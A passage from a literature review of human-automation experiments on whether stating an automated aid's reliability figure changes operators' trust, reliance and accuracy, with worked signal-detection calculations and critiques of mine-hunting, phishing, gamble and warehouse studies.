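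Schuler reports that in Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, telling participants the hit rate of an automated aid did not improve their detection performance. Participants did a simulated flight task in which they managed fuel, kept a target centred and monitored the aircraft's systems, all at once. Imperfect automation helped with the monitoring. Bagheri and Jamieson compared these participants with those in an earlier study who had received no reliability information.

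The comparison with an earlier sample is weak because participants were not randomly assigned to be informed or uninformed. If the earlier participants did better for some other reason, such as greater ability, their results could hide a real benefit of being informed. The hit rate was also not much use for deciding how often to check the automation, because the number of misses also depends on how often malfunctions occur. If the automation catches 80% of malfunctions, a pilot with one malfunction an hour should expect a miss every five hours, while a pilot with ten an hour should expect two misses every hour and needs to look at the instruments much more often.

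Another possibility is that the participants understood the figure but had no time to act on it. Someone who must also track a target and manage fuel can check the instruments only so often, whatever she believes about the automation.

### What the mine hunters heard

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest record of an experiment comparing informed and uninformed participants. Seventy people, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained a synthetic mine. Participants clicked where they saw a mine or on a box marked "NO MINE". They practised with feedback and then did four test blocks without it. They worked alone in two blocks of 50 images each. In the other two, of 100 images each, a program drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

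The program was correct on 83% of images in both aided blocks, with a d′ of about 2.0, and only its response bias changed between blocks.

| Per 100 images | Lower false-alarm setting | Higher false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 39 | 45 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Correct rejections | 44 | 38 |
| False-alarm rate | 12% | 24% |
| PPV | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| NPV | 0.80 | 0.88 |
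| Response bias (c) | +0.20 | −0.29 |

Every participant used both settings, in an order that varied between participants. Before the aided blocks, all participants heard that the program was imperfect and that its number of false alarms could change, and they saw an example of a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. Only the informed group heard which setting each block used.

The script for the informed group overstated how often the program gave false alarms. Participants were told to expect one on 24% or 12% "of the trials", but those are percentages of the mine-free images, which made up half of the trials. The true rate was 12% or 6% of trials, so anyone who took the statement literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. The script also said that the program might detect fewer or more mines at this setting, and the printed order of these alternatives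 wrongly pairs the higher false-alarm rate with fewer detected mines. That order may be only a slip in the published text, but the experiment is not a clean test of what an accurate statement does.

The script also presented the setting as a decision by the participant's commander. Purpose is one of Lee and See's bases for trust, so this could have raised the informed group's trust whatever reliability percentage they were then given.

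The informed group did trust the program more (p = 0.040). Group membership explained about 6% of the variation in trust not due to other factors in the analysis, so the effect was not large. Trust did not differ between the two settings in either group, although Knocton and colleagues had expected the higher false-alarm rate to reduce it. Their conclusion that false alarms reduced trust among uninformed participants goes further than this result, because that group's trust was lower than the informed group's at both settings and did not fall further with more false alarms.

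The groups also differed in response bias. The uninformed group's average bias was 1.12 at the lower setting and 1.01 at the higher one, so they reported mines somewhat more readily when the program did. The informed group's averages were 1.12 and 1.09, which did not differ significantly.

Telling participants the false-alarm rate did not significantly change their sensitivity or their confidence in their own ability. Participants averaged 70% of images correct in the first block without the program and 84% in the second, which shows how much they were still learning. With the program, they averaged 81% at the lower setting and 82% at the higher one. So participants did no better with the program at either setting than they had alone after practice, and their sensitivity at the higher setting was significantly worse than in the second unaided block.

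### Higher trust and a steadier bias

Knocton and colleagues interpret the informed group's results as a step towards more appropriate trust and use. Whether these results show better calibration depends on how much trust the program deserved.

The uninformed group's trust may have been too low, because without feedback they could judge the program only by how often it agreed with them. If their errors are independent, a participant who is right on 84% of the images will agree with a program that is right on 83% of them only about 72% of the time, and may conclude that the program is 72% reliable. Stating the program's reliability could correct this underestimate, which would mean that the informed group's higher trust better matched the program's actual reliability.

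The experiment could not confirm this, though, because Knocton and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate the program's reliability, and both versions of the program were equally reliable. Participants who trust any aid more after a briefing would give the same result. Testing whether the statement improves calibration requires a second aid that deserves less trust than uninformed participants give it. Calibration improves if the statement lowers trust in that aid and raises it in a good one, rather than raising trust in both. Wang and colleagues used two levels of reliability, which is an important advantage of their experiment.

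The steadier response bias also has to be judged against a standard. Knocton and colleagues argue that the uninformed group's shift was undesirable because the true share of images with mines had not changed. But at the higher setting, a rectangle was weaker evidence of a mine, and the absence of a rectangle was stronger evidence that there was none. An operator who used this information well would agree with the program less often when it showed a rectangle and more often when it didn't, and it isn't obvious how her overall response bias would change.

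Signal detection theory gives an answer. Take an operator with a d′ of 2, which corresponds to 84% correct if she leans neither way, and suppose that her errors are independent of the program's. For each image, she adds the evidence from the program to the evidence of her own eyes and reports a mine if the total favours one. The evidence from a rectangle is the logarithm of the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is ln(0.78/0.12) = 1.87 at the lower setting and ln(0.90/0.24) = 1.32 at the higher one. For no rectangle the values are −1.39 and −2.03. She would therefore require

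- at the lower setting, less evidence from her own eyes after a rectangle and moderately more after a silence
- at the higher setting, somewhat less after a rectangle and a great deal more after a silence.

Across all the images, these adjustments nearly cancel. Her overall bias would be +0.02 at the lower setting and −0.03 at the higher one, a shift of 0.05, while the program's own bias moved by 0.49. The uninformed group's bias moved by 0.11 and the informed group's by 0.03, so the informed group was slightly nearer to the ideal shift of 0.05. The ideal shift and both groups' shifts are small, because a change of 0.11 in bias alters a hit rate or a false-alarm rate by at most about 4 points.

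A participant who ignored the rectangles would also have a steady bias. Knocton and colleagues suggest that informed participants may have watched the program's cues more carefully and overridden them when necessary, but a single bias score for each block cannot distinguish this from disuse. Separate acceptance rates for rectangles and silences would have been a better test. The level of bias also matters more than its steadiness. All the averages were above 1, a strong leaning towards "no mine", whereas an ideal operator's bias would be close to zero.

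She would also be correct on about 90% of the images at either setting. The participants were correct on 81% or 82%, which is no better than the program alone. Shared errors probably explain part of the gap, since a poorly visible mine is hard for both the person and the program to detect. Even so, the informed group should have been able to do better, and ignorance of the program's false-alarm rate does not explain why it didn't.

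### When participants also see the answers

Participants in the mine experiment received the stated figure but no feedback. Schuler gave feedback after every trial to 78 students, who completed 100 trials of the task from his experiment with Yang, which combined tracking with a search for threats in photographs. The aid had the same hits and errors as the program with the 100 images, and so a PPV of 0.67 and an NPV of 0.75. Beforehand, he told one group of 26 nothing about these values, gave a second group the PPV and NPV, and gave a third the same information as frequencies.

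The table compares the first two groups. As before, blind compliance means following an alarm without looking at the photographs, and blind reliance means following a silence without looking at them.

| Trials | Blind compliance, uninformed | Blind compliance, informed | Blind reliance, uninformed | Blind reliance, informed | Total score, uninformed | Total score, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
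| 1–25 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 235 | 231 |
| 26–50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 256 | 251 |
| 51–75 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 268 | 277 |
| 76–100 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 276 | 280 |

The stated figures had no significant effect on blind compliance, blind reliance or the total score. Schuler argues that informed students adapted faster, because they settled into stable rates by the third quarter while the uninformed were still changing. That may be right, but a stated figure should help most in the first few trials, when the uninformed know nothing, and least at the end. In the first quarter, the students who knew the PPV and NPV behaved almost exactly like the uninformed. Only the group given frequencies relied on silences more from the beginning (0.48 in the first quarter), and by the end the two informed groups differed little.

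Informed students ignored slightly more alarms without looking at the photographs, 3% to 7% depending on the group and the quarter, compared with 1% or 2% for uninformed students. This is hard to justify, because with a PPV of 0.67 an unchecked alarm is twice as likely to be right as wrong, so a student who does not want to look should follow it. Knowing that a third of alarms are false may have made ignoring them seem more reasonable than it was.

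Two features of the experiment made a benefit hard to find. The data for the uninformed group came from another of Schuler's experiments, so the comparison is open to the same doubt as Bagheri and Jamieson's, though to a lesser degree. The aid's reliability was also close to 70%, the level at which Wickens and Dixon estimated that aids become worth having. Schuler chose this level because he expected students to follow a very good aid and ignore a very poor one whatever he told them, but he acknowledges that someone who knew the figures, including the PPV of 0.67, could still be unsure whether to follow the aid or check it.

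### Beliefs, trust, dependence and performance

A stated figure should affect perceived reliability most directly, but these experiments provide the least evidence on that outcome. Wang's participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, so a figure could help. Knocton and colleagues asked about trust and confidence but not about reliability. Without an estimate from each participant, it is impossible to tell whether an informed group that behaves like an uninformed one forgot the figure, disbelieved it, or believed it and saw no reason to change its behavior. Asking participants to estimate the aid's reliability at the end of each block would have been an easy way to find out.

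Trust rose in the mine experiment, and Bryant describes it as more appropriate among Wang's informed participants. The preference that Dzindolet and colleagues found is a similar kind of result. Trust may be easier to change than behaviour. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites two relevant meta-analyses in its literature review. In Sargent and colleagues (2023), transparency, meaning information about what an aid is doing and why, raised trust with an effect size of 0.81 and dependence with one of 0.45. In Patton and Wickens (2024), making an aid more reliable affected trust about twice as much as dependence. A rise in trust after a briefing is therefore weak evidence that behaviour will change by a similar amount.

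In Short's own two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow. The forecasts were 70% or 90% reliable, and some participants could see the raw data behind them. Trust was high with or without the data. Participants trusted the more reliable forecasts more, depended on them more and made more accurate decisions with them. The raw data tended to help most when the forecasts were 70% reliable. These results suggest that additional information helps more when the aid is wrong more often, and that a good aid can improve decisions without it, though the experiments did not test telling participants how reliable the aid was.

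Results on dependence vary with what participants were told and whether they also had feedback. Wang's informed participants moved closer to the optimal response bias. The informed mine hunters kept a steadier bias, which could mean better use or more neglect. Schuler's students who knew the PPV and NPV followed the aid about as often as the uninformed students.

Stating the aid's reliability made less difference to joint performance than to any other outcome. It did not raise sensitivity in the mine experiment, detection in Bagheri and Jamieson's flight task or total scores in Schuler's. Even a real improvement in dependence may raise accuracy very little, which makes these results less surprising. Wang's "unknown" response again provides an example. If 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, a participant's own d′ is 1.5, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, her accuracy on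 these targets would be as follows.

| What she believes about "unknown" targets | Her response bias | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% are enemies (true) | −0.92 | 85% |
| 67% are enemies | −0.46 | 83% |
| Half are enemies | 0 | 77% |

Hearing the true figure would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points for a participant whose estimate is 13 points too low, and by about seven and a half for one who assumed that "unknown" carried no information. Most uninformed participants are probably somewhere between the two, since even a few dozen cases with feedback are enough to notice that "unknown" targets are usually enemies.

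An experiment with 35 people in each group, like the mine experiment, would usually miss a gain of two points, because chance alone gives each person's score a standard error of about 4 points over 100 decisions, and people also differ in skill. So the lack of a significant effect on performance in these experiments makes a large benefit unlikely for the aids and tasks they used, but it can't rule out a small one.

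Wang's experiment shows the clearest benefit, and several of its features probably contributed. The reliability figure applied to the aid's only ambiguous response, so participants could use it directly to decide how readily to shoot. The hit rate in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment and the false-alarm rate in the mine experiment did not show operators how far to believe a particular report. Wang's two reliability levels also required visibly different behaviour, while the two settings in the mine experiment required nearly the same overall bias.

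Schuler's students were told the PPV and NPV, so giving operators a relevant figure does not guarantee better use of the aid. Unlike Wang's participants, they had a second task competing for their attention and an aid whose reports were about equally worth following and checking. Their uninformed classmates also saw the right answer after every trial, so they could work out much of what the informed group had been told. In the mine experiment, where nobody saw the answers, even an imperfect statement of reliability changed trust and response bias.

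## Does a stated figure still matter once operators see outcomes?

In the experiments that gave operators both a stated reliability figure and the outcome of each case, outcomes generally changed behaviour more than the figure did. Operators should weigh each source by the number of cases it is based on, but they do not seem to. Suppose the manufacturer measured a reliability of 95% on 1,000 cases, and the aid then makes three errors in an operator's first 20, a success rate of 85%. Pooling the two gives (950 + 17) / 1,020 = 94.8%. If the figure is accurate and the test cases resembled hers, her first 20 cases should hardly change her estimate.

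### Stated odds and sampled odds

Research on gambles offers one explanation. People choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them by trying the options, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 students in Israel choices between two options, with points worth two cents each. Half the students read the outcomes and their odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see what came up, and then chose one to play for money. Each student worked on three of the six problems below. The first option in each pair is worth slightly more on average.

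| Choice | Rare outcome | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4, or 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| Losing 3 for certain, or 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
| Losing 3 for certain, or 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing (20%) | 28% | 56% |
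| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

Students who read the odds tended to choose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, while students who sampled chose as if it were less likely. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except the second.

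Hertwig and colleagues attribute much of this to how little the students sampled. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, about seven times per button. In the fifth problem, 18 of 25 students never saw the prize of 32. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. When the rare outcome was a prize, students who had seen it too few times chose the option containing it 23% of the time, compared with 58% for the rest.

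This suggests that the students may have chosen sensibly on unrepresentative evidence, a reading Fox and Hadar put forward in 2006. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error does not fully explain the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience. The gap itself is well documented. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig describe it as systematic in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They analysed data from 28 publications, which they released as *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018).

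How much a stated figure helps experienced operators depends on the cause of the gap, which is disputed. If sampling error fully explains it, the gap will close as operators see more cases, and a stated figure will mostly help newcomers. If people also neglect rare events they have seen at their true rate, even experienced operators will worry too little about the aid's errors, and a stated figure could correct them if they heed it.

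### Rare errors of a good aid

An operator who receives a report can check it at a cost k or accept it and lose L if it is wrong. If a share e of reports are wrong, and her checks are perfect, checking pays when

e × L > k

or, put differently, when an error costs more than 1/e checks. The third problem in the table is this choice with the labels removed. The certain loss of 3 is the price of a check, and the 10% chance of losing 32 is the risk of accepting a report from an aid that is right 90% of the time. Checking is slightly better, at a cost of 3 against an average of 3.2. Most students who read the odds paid the certain loss, and most students who sampled took the risk.

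For an aid that is right 95% of the time, the correct rule is to check when an error would be more than 20 times as bad as the effort of checking. Suppose an operator who has read the figure treats the 5% risk as if it were 10%, while one who has learned it from use treats it as 2%. The first will check whenever an error is more than 10 times as bad as checking, and the second only when it is more than 50 times as bad. If an error is 15 times as bad, the first operator wastes effort on checking, and if it is 30 times as bad, the second skips checks that she should make. Below 10 and above 50 they behave identically, so an experiment that tests only those ranges will find no difference between them.

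So the gap implies that telling people an aid is 95% reliable could make them more wary of it than using it would, which designers may not expect.

Operators who have both the stated figure and the outcomes face a problem very similar to one that experimenters have posed with gambles, in which people repeatedly choose between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. People tend to prefer the certain loss at first, but with feedback they switch to the gamble in fewer than five trials. If operators did the same, they would begin by checking a 95% reliable aid and stop checking after a handful of cases, most likely before it had made an error. The stated figure would have little effect after that.

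A short memory would produce the same pattern even in someone with no bias on average. An operator who judges a 95% reliable aid by its last five reports will see no errors in them about 77% of the time, and will then act as if the aid never fails. After an error, she will act for a while as if it fails one time in five. Her estimates average out to the true 95%, but at most moments she trusts the aid too much. The ship-classification students' estimates also leaned on the latest case, which gives this some support, although those estimates were too low overall. People may overstate an aid's error rate when asked for a number and still neglect the errors when they choose.

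### Phishing emails

Systems that warn of phishing emails sometimes flag honest messages and miss fraudulent ones. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, used such a system to test whether the gap carries over to automated aids. In two experiments, people tried to pick out phishing emails with the system's help. The experimenters varied how reliable the system was, whether participants knew the reliability figure, whether they received feedback, and whether the task was easy or difficult.

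Feedback made participants' trust better calibrated, both in what they said and in what they did. The stated figure increased only their reported trust. A more reliable system greatly improved performance, though the size of the benefit seemed to depend on task difficulty.

Chen and colleagues regard this as a description–experience gap that extends to common events as well as rare ones, but the label fits only loosely. In the gambles, reading the odds and sampling the outcomes pushed the same choice in opposite directions, whereas in the phishing task one way of learning changed behaviour and the other changed only the ratings. If the gap applied, a stated error rate should also have made people warier, but it raised their trust.

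Experience can also teach more than a stated figure does. A gambler who samples a button learns only its odds, so she ends up knowing roughly what someone who read them knows. But a participant who gets feedback on emails learns how often the system is right, how often she is right herself, and what phishing emails look like. Suppose she follows the system in 40% of cases regardless of its quality, and it is right 60% of the time. If feedback improves her own judgement from 65% correct to 75%, her final accuracy rises from 63% to 69%, even if she learns nothing about the system.

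Knowing her own accuracy is also what lets her use the figure. When she and the system disagree on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the chance that the system is right is

r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

where r is its reliability and a is her own accuracy. If she is right on 70% of emails, a 90% reliable system wins 79% of their disagreements and a 60% reliable one wins 39%. With the good system, the figure alone is nearly enough, because almost anybody should defer to it. With the poor one, she has to know whether she herself is better or worse than 60%, which is not obvious to somebody who has never seen the answers.

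CPS-VO's *A Human Information-Processing Analysis of Online Deception Detection* (2016), a progress report on the research project behind these experiments, also reports that participants underestimated the system's reliability even when they were told the figure. The stated figure affected their trust ratings, while feedback affected their estimates of reliability. This is odd, because the figure directly answered the question about reliability. For people without feedback, the underestimate makes some sense. Judged by its agreement with their own answers, a good system looks worse than it is, and they may settle on an estimate between that impression and the figure. Participants may also have taken the announcement as an endorsement, which would raise their trust without settling their estimate of reliability.

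### False alarms, misses and the same 60%

Chen, Proctor and Li reported in *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* (2016) that a pilot study suggested the type of error might be critical. Chen, Mishler and Hu followed this up in *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust* (2021). In the experiment as they first presented it in 2018, 510 people recruited online each classified 20 emails with help from an automated system. The system was right on 60% or 90% of the emails, and its errors were either all false alarms or all misses. Some participants knew the exact percentage, and some received feedback after each email. The experiment measured trust by how often participants agreed with the system and by a rating at the end.

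If half of the 20 emails were phishing (an assumption, to make the arithmetic simple), the four systems would look like this:

| System | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% reliable, false alarms only | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 60% reliable, misses only | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 90% reliable, false alarms only | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
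| 90% reliable, misses only | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

A participant who knows only that her system is 60% reliable cannot tell that one of its two kinds of report is always correct. With feedback, she could notice this within a few emails.

Participants agreed less with systems that gave false alarms than with systems that missed phishing emails. They agreed too often with the 60% reliable system that missed them, though feedback reduced this. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern. The likely reason is that phishing emails are designed to look legitimate, so a participant fooled by one that the system missed sees no error and agrees. An unnecessary warning on an ordinary message from a colleague is much easier to spot. Operators therefore need feedback on misses more than on false alarms, but outside the laboratory they are less likely to get feedback on misses, because a missed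 phishing email is discovered only if somebody falls for it and reports it.

Chen, Mishler and Hu found that feedback and higher reliability both raised accuracy, while the stated reliability figure alone did not. Yet they also list the figure among the things that improved performance. Both can be true only if the figure helped in some combinations and not others, for example alongside feedback or with a more reliable aid. That is consistent with their advice to show users both the figure and feedback whenever possible, provided the aid is reliable.

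Across the phishing experiments, feedback had most of the effect on behaviour and accuracy, while the stated figure mainly affected reported trust. The two effects did not simply add up, and neither fully replaced the other.

### One hundred trials with the answer after each

Schuler's experiment with 78 students is a harder test for a stated figure, because every student saw the result of every trial. Telling students the aid's two predictive values did not significantly change how often they followed the aid or how well they scored, and neither did giving the same values as frequencies (counts of cases). Experience changed their behavior much more. Between the first 25 trials and the last 25, the share of alarms that students followed without looking at the photographs rose by more than 20 percentage points in every group.

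Silences look more promising for the figures. The table gives the share of silences after which students looked at the photographs.

| Trials | No figures | Predictive values | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 26–50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 51–75 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 76–100 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

This pattern fits Schuler's claim that the informed students adapted faster. He suggests that the figures saved them the effort of estimating the aid's accuracy from scratch. This explanation is reasonable, but he reports tests only of the groups' overall levels and of the change over time, not of whether the groups changed at different speeds.

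The experiment was also too small to settle the question. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.08, so two groups must differ by roughly 0.2 in a given quarter for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The 0.16 gap between the first two groups in the third quarter could be real or due to chance.

Stating frequencies may well have encouraged reliance, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. In the last quarter, ten of the 26 students in the frequency group relied on nearly all silences without checking, compared with five given predictive values and four given no figures. Schuler reports a highly significant difference between the groups (a chi-square of 16.61), but that value matches the result of adding up the counts from all four quarters, which counts each student four times. The same test on the last quarter alone gives 4.3, with a p-value of about 0.12.

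The stated figures may have helped students judge how far to trust alarms relative to silences. This aid's silences were more trustworthy than its alarms, and the average loss from wrongly accepting a silence was smaller because it happened less often. Yet in the last quarter, even after 75 trials with feedback, uninformed students blindly followed 55% of alarms and only 42% of silences. Students given predictive values blindly followed 57% of alarms and 51% of silences, and those given frequencies followed 55% and 54%. Both informed groups still followed alarms more often than silences, but the gap was smaller. Perhaps the uninformed students minded missing a threat more than raising a needless alarm, which seeing outcomes alone would not change.

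Over all four quarters, average scores added up to 1,036 points for the uninformed group, 1,039 for the group given predictive values (0.4% more) and 1,060 for the group given frequencies (2.4% more). Even if both differences are real, a figure that speeds up learning by 25 trials is of little use to someone who will use the aid for a year. It would be more useful to someone who uses the aid once a month or moves between aids, since they spend a larger share of their time learning.

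Another of Schuler's experiments suggests why the stated figures had so little effect once people received feedback. Each of five groups of 25 students used an aid with different predictive values. Using feedback from trial to trial, the students adjusted their responses to alarms to the PPV and their responses to silences to the NPV. People can evidently learn much of the information in the figures if they see the correct answer on every trial.

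The uninformed group in the 78-student experiment was one of those five, so its comparison with the informed groups is open to doubt. The comparison between predictive values and frequencies is not affected.

The choice of aid is a more basic limit. When an aid is right about 70% of the time, it is unclear whether to follow it or check it. It also errs about 30% of the time, above Hertwig and colleagues' 20% cut-off for a rare event, so the description–experience gap makes no prediction about it. Schuler expected students to follow a much better aid whatever he told them, but the gambles suggest that a stated figure and experience should have different effects with such an aid. People told the figure should check too often at first, and everybody should check too seldom later.

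To see that, an experimenter would need an aid that is right about 95% of the time, errors penalized roughly 20 times as heavily as checks, and several hundred trials, enough for each participant to see at least a dozen errors. Participants with the 90% reliable phishing system saw two errors.

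## What happens when the stated figure is wrong or goes out of date?

An aid's stated reliability may be wrong because the manufacturer tested it only on easy cases or a trainer misremembered the figure. It may also go out of date if the aid changes after the manual is printed. The harm depends on how soon the operator corrects the figure and what she does in the meantime.

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) had people use an aid that was correct 75% of the time while also doing a second task. They told one group that the aid was 90% reliable, another the true figure of 75%, and a third 60%. One experiment lasted two days and another four.

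Before using the aid, participants expected it to be about as reliable as they had been told. The 90% groups then lowered their estimates, which no longer differed from the true value of 75% after the first day in either experiment. The 60% groups' estimates were still below 75% at the end, even after four days. Yet the groups differed little in compliance and reliance, which mostly stayed level or rose with experience. Barg-Walkow and Rogers conclude that understating an aid's reliability has a long-lasting effect on how people perceive it, but that a wrong figure does not appear to affect how they use it.

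Both wrong figures were off by 15 points, so the size of the error can't explain why only one of them lasted. But the contrast may be less sharp than it sounds. "No different from 75%" means that any remaining gap was within the noise, and a group four points too high could pass that test while a group six points too low failed it.

### Why a low figure might last longer

An operator who simply counted cases would correct a stated figure that was too low as quickly as one that was too high. Suppose she treats the stated figure as worth 100 cases of her own experience. After 100 real cases with the 75% reliable aid, she would estimate 67.5% if she had been told 60% and 82.5% if she had been told 90%. After 400 cases, the estimates would be 72% and 78%. Counting cases therefore can't explain the asymmetry by itself.

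The 60% groups used the aid almost as much as the others, which counts against the explanation that people who expect little from an aid ignore it and so never find out that its advice was good. Doubting an aid also doesn't necessarily hide its successes. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009), a report from the same laboratory, used a tractor simulation in which drivers could hold down a key to look at the field ahead. A driver who doubted an alarm and looked would see whether it was right, so she would learn at least as much about the aid as a driver who obeyed. The explanation is more plausible outside the laboratory, where an operator can switch off an aid that sounds poor and never discover that it was better than described.

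Another possibility is that people notice errors more than successes. Yang and colleagues found that a failure lowered trust by more than a success raised it. Suppose an operator updates her estimate by the delta rule, but with a learning rate of α₊ after a success and a higher rate of α₋ after a failure. For an aid of reliability r, her estimate stops moving on average when it reaches

r α₊ / [r α₊ + (1 − r) α₋]

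If failures count twice as much as successes, estimates for an aid that is correct 75% of the time should settle at 60%. This would keep the 60% group where it began. But the formula does not include the starting point, so the 90% group's estimates should also have fallen towards 60% over four days, and they stayed close to 75%.

People's expectations could affect what they notice. Mayer and colleagues review research in social psychology which found that people seek out information that confirms their expectations and process it more fully. An operator who expects many errors would then notice the errors, which confirm her expectation, and pass over the successes. One who expects few errors would tend to do the opposite, but an error that loses her points is hard to overlook. Confirmation and the prominence of errors would therefore both draw the 60% group's attention to errors, while in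 the 90% group confirmation would draw attention to successes instead. This explanation fits the results, but testing it would require asking participants how many errors they remembered.

Anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a number one has started with, explains only half of the pattern by itself. It would leave the 60% group too low and the 90% group too high. It works better if people also tend to be pessimistic about imperfect aids. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate such aids, possibly because they expect perfection and react strongly when they don't get it. Suppose that experience alone would leave people believing that the 75% aid is 70% reliable, and that they give the stated figure a quarter of the weight in their estimate:

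| Figure stated | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 70 | 75% |
| 75% | 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 70 | 71% |
| 60% | 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 70 | 67.5% |

The 90% group would then have reached the right answer because two mistakes cancelled out, not because it had learned the aid's true reliability. The weights are invented, but they produce the pattern Barg-Walkow and Rogers found, as long as a four-point error in the 75% group was too small to detect. Of the explanations here, this one needs the fewest special assumptions. A fourth group that heard no figure would have tested it, because its estimates would show what people conclude from experience alone.

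The two figures may also have differed in how firmly people believed them. Before Mayer and colleagues described a particular system to their students, they asked how often automated systems in general work as intended, and the average answer was about 89%. A figure of 90% adds almost nothing to what people already assume, while a figure of 60% tells them something new. Few people would suspect a designer of making an aid sound worse than it is.

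### Descriptions instead of figures

Mayer and colleagues changed people's expectations of an aid just by changing its description. The "high" description said the aid was a well-proven product from an established company and was likely to make no errors. The "low" description said it was an untested prototype that would perform at a low level. In a questionnaire study with 53 students, those who read the high description expected the system to work 95% of the time, and those who read the low one expected 72%. Expectations also varied far more among the students who read the low description, with a standard deviation of 20 points against 4.

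In a small experiment with the tractor simulation, these expectations seemed to have a large effect on behaviour. Students given the high description looked at the field about twice in 30 minutes, while those given the low description looked about 31 times. But the analysis covered only 13 people, after Mayer and colleagues had excluded two for checking far more than everyone else. One of those two had been given the high description, and with so few people, the exclusion probably made the difference look much clearer.

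In the main experiment, 60 younger and 60 older adults managed a simulated warehouse. They matched incoming packages to a list while an aid announced when a truck was full and ready to leave. They could look inside the truck, but only by leaving the packages. The aid was 90% reliable for the first 120 trucks. Its errors were all false alarms for half the participants and all misses for the other half. Besides the high and low groups, a "standard" group heard that the aid was very reliable but could make errors, and heard an explanation of false alarms and misses.

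Among the younger adults, the high group depended on the aid for 58% of the first 40 trucks, the low group for 41% and the standard group for 35%. By the second block of 40 the description had no statistically significant effect, and Mayer and colleagues conclude that the effects of expectations fade after 20 to 30 minutes. Their averages support this less clearly. The table shows how often younger adults complied with the aid's announcements. (The compliance averages printed for the first block contradict the rest of the report, so the values here come from its figures for overall dependence and reliance.)

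| Description | Trucks 1–40 | Trucks 41–80 | Trucks 81–120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 62% | 58% |
| Low | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| Standard | 49% | 55% | 54% |

The gap between the high and low groups was 16 points in each of the first two blocks and narrowed only to about 10 in the third. The main change between the first two blocks was that the standard group moved from the bottom to the middle. With 20 people in each group, a difference between two groups has a standard error of about 10 points, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect vanished or lasted an hour. Detecting a 16-point gap reliably would take about 65 people per group.

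The older adults complied with the aid more overall, and the descriptions affected them less. In the first block, the low group depended on the aid almost as much as the high group did.

In both Mayer and colleagues' experiments and Barg-Walkow and Rogers' study, a short introduction was enough to set people's expectations, even when it was badly wrong, and differences in use were hard to find after the early part of the task. The early effect in the warehouse is consistent with the later work, because a difference that lasted 20 minutes could easily disappear in an average over a whole day. Mayer and colleagues asked about expectations only before the task, so their experiments can't show whether a low expectation lasts longer than the behaviour that goes with it.

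In luggage screening, however, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) found that a misleading label had no effect when the aid was 90% reliable. As Mayer and colleagues describe the study, some participants had an aid labeled "expert" and others had an identical one labeled "novice". When the aids were 70% reliable, participants at first relied more on the expert, then lost that extra confidence as it made errors. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people screening luggage had enough attention to spare to notice how good the 90% aid was, while people doing the warehouse task did not. If so, a wrong figure should matter most to busy operators.

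### When the cases change

A figure can be accurate on the test set and wrong for the operator who reads it. Suppose the mine-hunting program is right on 90% of images of smooth sand and 60% of images of rock. If the manufacturer tests it on 800 sandy images and 200 rocky ones, its reliability is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

An operator whose stretch of seabed is 70% rock has a program that is right on

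0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%

of images. The program has not changed and the manufacturer made no mistake, yet the figure is 15 points too high for her. That is the same overstatement as in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's 90% groups, who corrected it within a day.

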